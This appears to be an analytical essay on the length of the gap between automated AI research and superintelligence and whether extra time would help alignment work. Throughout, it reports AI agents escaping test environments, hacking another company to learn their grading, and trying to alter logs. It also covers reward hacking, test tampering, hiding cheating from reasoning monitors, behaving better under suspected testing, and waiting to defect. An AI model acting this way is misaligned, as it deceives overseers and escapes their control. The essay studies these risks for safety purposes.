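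Energy is only one part of an economy. Binder calculated from American industrial data that an economy in which robots and computers replaced human workers would take at least about seven months to double. With free energy, the minimum would fall only to about five and a half months, because making machine tools and steel would then limit growth. He thinks chips and robots, with their long supply chains, might be harder to speed up than solar power. The person who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that his work shows that rapid growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

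### Which delays a laboratory can avoid

A laboratory can avoid most adoption problems by using its models for its own research. It doesn't have to persuade a hospital to change its procedures or wait for a customer's legal department. Its researchers can adopt a new model within days. OpenAI's heaviest users increased their spending on coding agents about sevenfold in one summer.

Internal use also weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main conclusions. They argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, so society has many chances to influence them and can worry less about how fast capabilities improve. But a company that lets AI run its research has deployed it in the way that most affects the length of the gap, and customers, insurers and most regulators have no part in that decision.

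The company still has to pay for computing. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion available, including an undrawn credit line, and was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. If it had no customers, that money would cover nearly four years of compute at the current rate, or about 16 months if spending kept quadrupling annually. Other costs would shorten both periods, and lenders might become unwilling to lend. But a leading laboratory could probably pay for the first year of a gap without selling anything.

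| Cause of delay | Can internal use avoid it? | What it mainly delays |
|---|---|---|
| Customers are slow to reorganise their work | Yes | Economic effects, and later revenue |
| Regulators must approve a medical or financial product | Yes | Effects in that field |
| A government restricts a model's release or export | Mostly | Sales |
| Investors lose confidence | For a year or so, with enough cash | Chips, and therefore capability |
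| Data centres wait for permits or grid connections | No | Chips, and therefore capability |
| The law limits compute for AI research | No | Capability |
| A technology is physically hard to build | No | That technology |

Law and politics therefore affect the gap only if they restrict a laboratory's research or its supply of chips. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) mentions that the American government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a few days after its release because of its hacking abilities. Such controls cost a company foreign sales and might inconvenience its foreign researchers, but they don't stop it from using the model to develop the next one. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap on research compute would slow that work directly. Local opposition to data centres would have an effect somewhere between the two, since a company can often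 build elsewhere.

Political resistance could delay the effects of superintelligence for much longer, because governments control land, licences and public services. Binder doubts that this resistance would last. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, he estimates that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation, and argues that competition makes it hard for anyone to hold growth down. A country that doubled its output every year would produce 32 times its original output after five years, and a neighbour that had refused to automate might feel it had to follow.

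Competition would put similar pressure on limits to AI research. A limit that the United States alone enforced might delay superintelligence only until developers elsewhere caught up. Chinese developers are about three years behind, judging by the size of their largest data centres.

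## Whether a long gap would give alignment research more usable attempts

Some of the people who worry most about superintelligence have welcomed signs that it might take longer. When Daniel Kokotajlo lengthened his timeline by a few years, he compared it to getting a better prognosis from a doctor, though he has since shortened it again. Transformer also quotes Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, as saying "Thank God we have more time." Their relief makes sense only if alignment researchers could use the extra years. That depends on how much more capable each new model is than the last, and on what is slowing progress.

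### The hopeful argument

Paul Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center, was early to argue that AI progress would be gradual. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. People would therefore live with very powerful AI for some time before anyone built overwhelmingly powerful AI.

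He explained why this matters for alignment in a 2022 reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Christiano agreed that people would have to succeed on their first attempt with an AI that could overpower them. But he expected them to learn a great deal from experiments and failures before then, as engineers do in other fields.

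A long gap would give alignment researchers more chances to learn. Developers would build more generations of models, each only slightly more capable than the last, and could correct faults in models still too weak to do much harm.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that the events of 2026 fit this view. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and attacked other companies' systems. The public learned of this while such agents were still far from being able to cause serious harm and bad at hiding their traces.

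Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument about timing. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models couldn't yet deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little about alignment from studying them. Today's models can do both, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that even an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. He is arguing for a deliberate slowdown, but the same reasoning would make a natural gap valuable, since researchers could learn even more from the models available by then.

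Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, says in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that a safe transition requires three abilities: safety progress (developing new capabilities safely), risk evaluation (tracking how dangerous they are) and capability restraint (holding development back when necessary). A natural gap would allow more time for the first two. It would also partly replace restraint, because shortages would hold capabilities back without anyone having to decide to.

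### How many attempts, and how large

Anthropic released a new leading model about five times in 2025, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February to Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Releases have remained frequent, and *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that appeared within a few weeks of each other. At five releases a year, one company would release 5 models in a one-year gap, 25 in a five-year gap and 75 in a fifteen-year gap.

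These numbers are little help in judging safety without the size of each step. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is ten doublings of software efficiency beyond automated research, or about 45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The last two columns of the table assume that progress accelerates, with returns to research effort (r) of 1.5.

| Length of gap | Releases | Average gain per release | Gain from the first release | Gain from the last release |
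|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 9 points | 4 points | 20 points |
| 5 years | 25 | 1.8 points | 0.7 points | 6 points |
| 15 years | 75 | 0.6 points | 0.2 points | 2 points |

In the one-year gap, the last release would improve on the one before it by more than the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers who had just corrected the previous model would have little reason to expect their methods to work on the new one.

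A five-year gap is much better, but less so than its length suggests. If progress accelerates, about 20 of the 45 points come in the final year. Researchers would have four years to study models from the first 25 or so points, but only one year for the rest, when the models would be most dangerous. Steady progress over the same five years would be safer.

A developer could try to keep its steps small by studying the model after every one-point gain, which would require 45 rounds of alignment work. The work would last seven and a half years at two months a round, or less than two years at two weeks a round. But by the end of the one-year gap, AI would be gaining a point every two days, compared with about one a month by the end of the fifteen-year gap. A developer can therefore keep its steps small in a short gap only if it does alignment work extremely quickly or stops improving the model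 while it works.

### Whether failures show themselves and anyone notices

An attempt is useful only if the model's fault becomes visible, someone notices it, the developer takes the time to correct it, and the correction still works in stronger models.

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is the best recent evidence that serious faults do become visible. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to alter the records of their actions. Amodei thinks a more capable group with similar faults could have caused catastrophic damage, and reports that milder incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

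This is only partly reassuring, because the agents tried to change their records. They failed, but better hackers might have succeeded. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the agents were incompetent at hiding their traces, which is a good reason to study such agents now but only weak evidence that later failures will be as easy to see.

Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the model o3 not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and experiments that changed this reasoning showed that the suspicion made them behave better. Some of the improvement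 might therefore disappear in real use.

A careless correction can make a fault harder to see. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. A developer that mistook this for successful alignment work would have been worse off than before, and a longer gap would have given it more opportunities to repeat the mistake.

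Noticing a failure can also take months. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), agents in the OpenAI incidents began breaking loose in May, became much more active online in June and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI disclosed this at the end of July, and METR published a fuller and more alarming account in late August. In the meantime, groups of agents had organised themselves, disappeared and started again several times.

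OpenAI's staff may have understood some of this before the public did, but the two to three months between the first escapes and the first disclosure is about as long as the usual time between releases. In the table's fifteen-year gap, AI would gain at most about two points in that time. At the end of the one-year gap, it would gain about 20, so the developer might discover a fault in a model after already using it to build a far more capable one.

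Christiano thinks companies' risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect when "things are starting to go off the rails" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). More time would help companies improve both, but only if they looked for faults throughout the gap instead of waiting for an incident.

### Whether corrections last

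Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task, shows how a correction can work at first and later prove inadequate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to make software tests pass without solving the underlying problem. Anthropic reported that the Claude 4 models, released three months later, were 65% less likely to use shortcuts and loopholes on tasks that invited them. This round of alignment work succeeded at an ordinary release pace.

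But the wider problem persisted. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes tampered with the code that scored its work. A year later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Researchers had known about the fault for at least a year and had strong reasons to correct it, yet more capable agents showed it in a more dangerous form. This shows that knowing about a fault isn't enough to remove it from the next few generations of models. Both incidents involved OpenAI's models, so they don't show that Anthropic's correction failed.

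Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for only the next few generations. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He hopes AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

A longer gap would leave more time to replace each method before it stopped working. Suppose a correction works until models have gained ten ECI points. At the average pace in the table, it would last more than three years in a fifteen-year gap, about 13 months in a five-year gap and less than three months in a one-year gap. Three months may be too short even to find out that the correction has stopped working.

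Automated AI research has a problem that ordinary engineering doesn't, because the models that need correcting also help to build their successors. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP, Eli Lifland describes the ending of *AI 2027* in which the companies keep racing. In that ending, misaligned systems do all of the research, so they give the next generation their own goals instead of their developer's. Chan and colleagues warn that such systems could "poison" the development of later models. If this happened early in the gap, further generations would multiply the original fault, and researchers would need to work out which past results they could still trust.

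Whether automated researchers will help with alignment is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite AI systems that found better solutions to one safety research problem than human experts had, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reports that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If models are less useful for alignment than for making AI more capable, automation will leave alignment further behind, and the gap before superintelligence will have to be longer to give the same benefit.

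### Whether developers take the time

Anthropic and OpenAI have both shown that they will sometimes delay training. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its models from theft and improve its alignment work. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident forced the delay. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called six weeks very substantial given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Reece (2026) reports in *Today's AI safety posts* that OpenAI also paused training during 2026.

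Anthropic has also announced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei, quoted by Reece, said this would stop a new model from immediately improving the next one and would give people more time to study it. Two weeks might be enough to find an obvious fault, but METR's account of the escapes at OpenAI came more than three months after the first of them.

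Human involvement also slows research down, and Narayanan thinks this is good. He wrote in his September note that people don't have to check every task, as long as the overall process gives them enough opportunities to intervene and companies invest in human understanding. He thinks a closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, could destroy this balance, and he considers such loops a better target for regulation than training compute or superintelligence.

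By definition, the gap starts when AI research no longer needs people, so this safeguard is strongest before the gap and could last into it only if companies chose to keep people involved. The longer people stay out of the work, the harder it may be to bring them back. Chan and colleagues warn that people could lose the opportunities to find problems and the expertise to fix them. A fifteen-year gap would be long enough for most researchers with direct experience of building models to change jobs or retire.

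Developers do have one selfish reason to wait. A company can't rely on automated researchers that cheat on experiments or misreport their results, so misalignment might slow self-improvement. Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed this possibility in a November podcast. The incentive to wait is much weaker for faults that don't spoil the research. A system that did excellent research while planning to act against its developer later would give the company no commercial reason to stop.

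### How the cause of the gap affects safety work

If a shortage of experiment compute causes the gap, alignment researchers will be short of compute too. They need chips to train models with deliberate faults, test possible corrections and repeat the tests on larger models. Suppose a company gives 10% of its experiment compute to alignment and the rest to capabilities, and each step up in capability takes 90 units of capabilities compute. The alignment team will get 10 units per step whether the step takes a month or a year.

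In that situation, a longer gap would give researchers more time to think and read transcripts but no more experiments for each increase in capability. Giving alignment a larger share of compute would help far more. With an even split, alignment would get 90 units per step instead of 10, and each step would take 1.8 times as long. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap on compute for capabilities research could have a similar effect if companies gave some of the freed chips to safety work.

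If real-world data were scarce, AI might become superhuman at AI research while remaining mediocre at management, medicine and politics. Chan and colleagues think society might have more time to respond if AI were superhuman only in narrow fields such as mathematics and hacking. Companies would also have to deploy their models in the real world to collect the missing data, and their customers would then find faults that internal tests had missed.

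However, superhuman ability is hardest to oversee in AI research. A team might be unable to tell whether its automated researchers had fixed a fault or trained the next model to hide it. Better hacking skills would also make it easier for a system to escape or alter its records. Christiano thinks people might have very little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. Extra years in this kind of gap would help only if researchers learned to check work they could no longer do themselves.

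Slow public adoption could hide faults in the most capable models, because companies use their newest models internally first and may do so for a long time before any customers can notice problems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they paid too little attention to the risks of developing and testing models, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The Hugging Face incident happened during testing, before any customer was involved. Slow adoption would give governments and employers time to prepare for AI's effects, but would do little to make the models inside a laboratory safer.

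Companies could make up for this by giving outsiders more access. Anthropic has started to publish a measure of how well people can oversee its agents, along with its figures on automation and compute. It also plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. But Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, so access alone may not inform the public.

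The best gap for alignment might be one in which ideas for improving capabilities became harder to find. Alignment researchers would then have plenty of computing power, automated help and time. This would help less if alignment ideas also ran short, but alignment is a younger field and may have more easy discoveries left.

### Competition and failures that appear late

Competition could use up the time a long gap provides. Lifland and his colleagues tried to write an ending to *AI 2027* in which solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but they struggled to make the politics believable. In the ending they published, the leading company slows down and succeeds, though it has little time to check that its corrections work. Lifland says on the podcast that the company isn't very confident of success and partly gets lucky.

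With a longer gap, a company would fall less far behind its competitors by being cautious. A company that missed one release to correct a fault would be behind by about 20 points at the end of the table's one-year gap, but by only about two at the end of the fifteen-year gap. If a shortage of chips or data limited everyone, competitors would also find it harder to take advantage of the delay. This is a good reason to expect companies to take more care, though they might still fear losing customers or investors.

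More companies would reach the frontier during a long gap, and the safety of the world might depend on the least careful of them. Chinese developers are perhaps three years behind in computing capacity, so they could catch up during a fifteen-year gap. Amodei hopes that competition can also spread good practices. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies often become interested in the same practices. A long gap would give this process more time to work. It would probably work best where rival companies recruited the same people, and much less well between countries.

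MIRI's researchers have a more fundamental objection, that AI may pass through the useful range of ability too quickly. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), they point out that Go programs went from never beating the worst human professionals to never losing to the best within a year. If AI research followed the same path, few models would be capable enough to show the important faults but too weak to be dangerous.

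Go is an imperfect comparison because a program can play millions of complete games against itself, and each game has a clear winner. A gap of many years would also mean that this rapid jump hadn't happened in general ability. It could still happen in a particular skill, such as hacking or deception, while other abilities improved slowly.

Even if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers might not see a fault that appears only once a system is powerful enough. A system with goals of its own might cooperate for as long as it expected to lose a conflict, and stop when it expected to win. The good behavior of seventy-five models would then be poor evidence about the seventy-sixth. Christiano accepted in his 2022 reply that people would have to get the critical attempt right the first time. Researchers could still use weaker, earlier models to learn to detect separate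 parts of the problem, such as deception, evasion of tests or interference with records, but they couldn't be sure that their methods would work on the first system able to defeat them.

### Slowing down on purpose

If the natural gap is too short, developers or governments could try to lengthen it. Christiano, who once argued that progress would be gradual, now thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless companies slow down. In November 2026 he called on them to pause work on algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and American companies would feel unable to stop even if they saw their models going wrong. He recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

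The AI Futures Project made a similar call that month. Lifland and colleagues wrote that using a misaligned superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to improve itself would leave the world in an extremely bad position. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) explains that he and his colleagues want a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. If China refused, they would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. They think making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, even with AI helping with safety research.

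Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first. He instead proposes laws to slow development. One would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and a government agency could extend the wait.

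The AI Futures Project estimated how long such measures would delay AI progress. If every improvement had to wait 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, SAR would arrive about two months later, and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) about three and a half to five months later. The interval between the two would grow by roughly one and a half to three months, enough for about one extra release. Anthropic's 14-day period, if it continued throughout the takeoff, would delay SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. The six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low.

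The length of a delay to capabilities understates its benefit if people use the time well. Anthropic could make good use of six weeks to improve its alignment training, even while the rest of its research continued. But none of these measures comes close to turning a one-year gap into a five-year one. The mathematician Olle Häggström reaches a similar conclusion in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), where he multiplies a 14-day wait by six generations to get 84 days. That is longer than Lifland's estimate, partly because Häggström generously assumes that all progress stops during each wait.

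A limit on capabilities would restrict the size of each step more directly than a limit on time. Kaplan describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for companies to agree on a series of capability limits. Each company would promise not to cross the next limit until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on how well a model predicts text after pretraining, but that measure alone would miss gains from post-training, such as those in Claude Sonnet. Companies would also need a convincing test of whether they had reached each milestone, and the evidence that some models behave better when they suspect they are being tested suggests that this would be difficult.

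A deliberate slowdown has some advantages over a natural gap. Companies could stop capabilities research but keep running alignment experiments, whereas a chip shortage would hold back both. They could also save most of the delay for the final steps, when capability would otherwise rise fastest. The main disadvantage is that a deliberate slowdown, unlike a chip shortage, lasts only as long as people support it. A company or government can abandon an agreement after an election, a financial loss or a rumour that someone else is cheating.

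Enforcement could also be intrusive. In November, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on training the most advanced models. Max Hodak, who runs a brain-implant company, objected that a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). His claim seems exaggerated for the largest training runs, which need huge, easily visible data centres. It would be more plausible if better algorithms let small groups train dangerous models on ordinary hardware, which might eventually happen during a long pause.

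Others fear that development would never restart. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this hard to understand, because people would have every reason to return to a technology with such large benefits. She compares the fear to refusing to put out a fire on your clothes in case you never get warm again.

A person's view of the natural gap affects how urgent a deliberate one seems. Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation and thinks it is too early to pause. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Both think even the lower probability justifies serious planning, and that the United States should stop antagonising China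 if it may later need China's agreement to a treaty.
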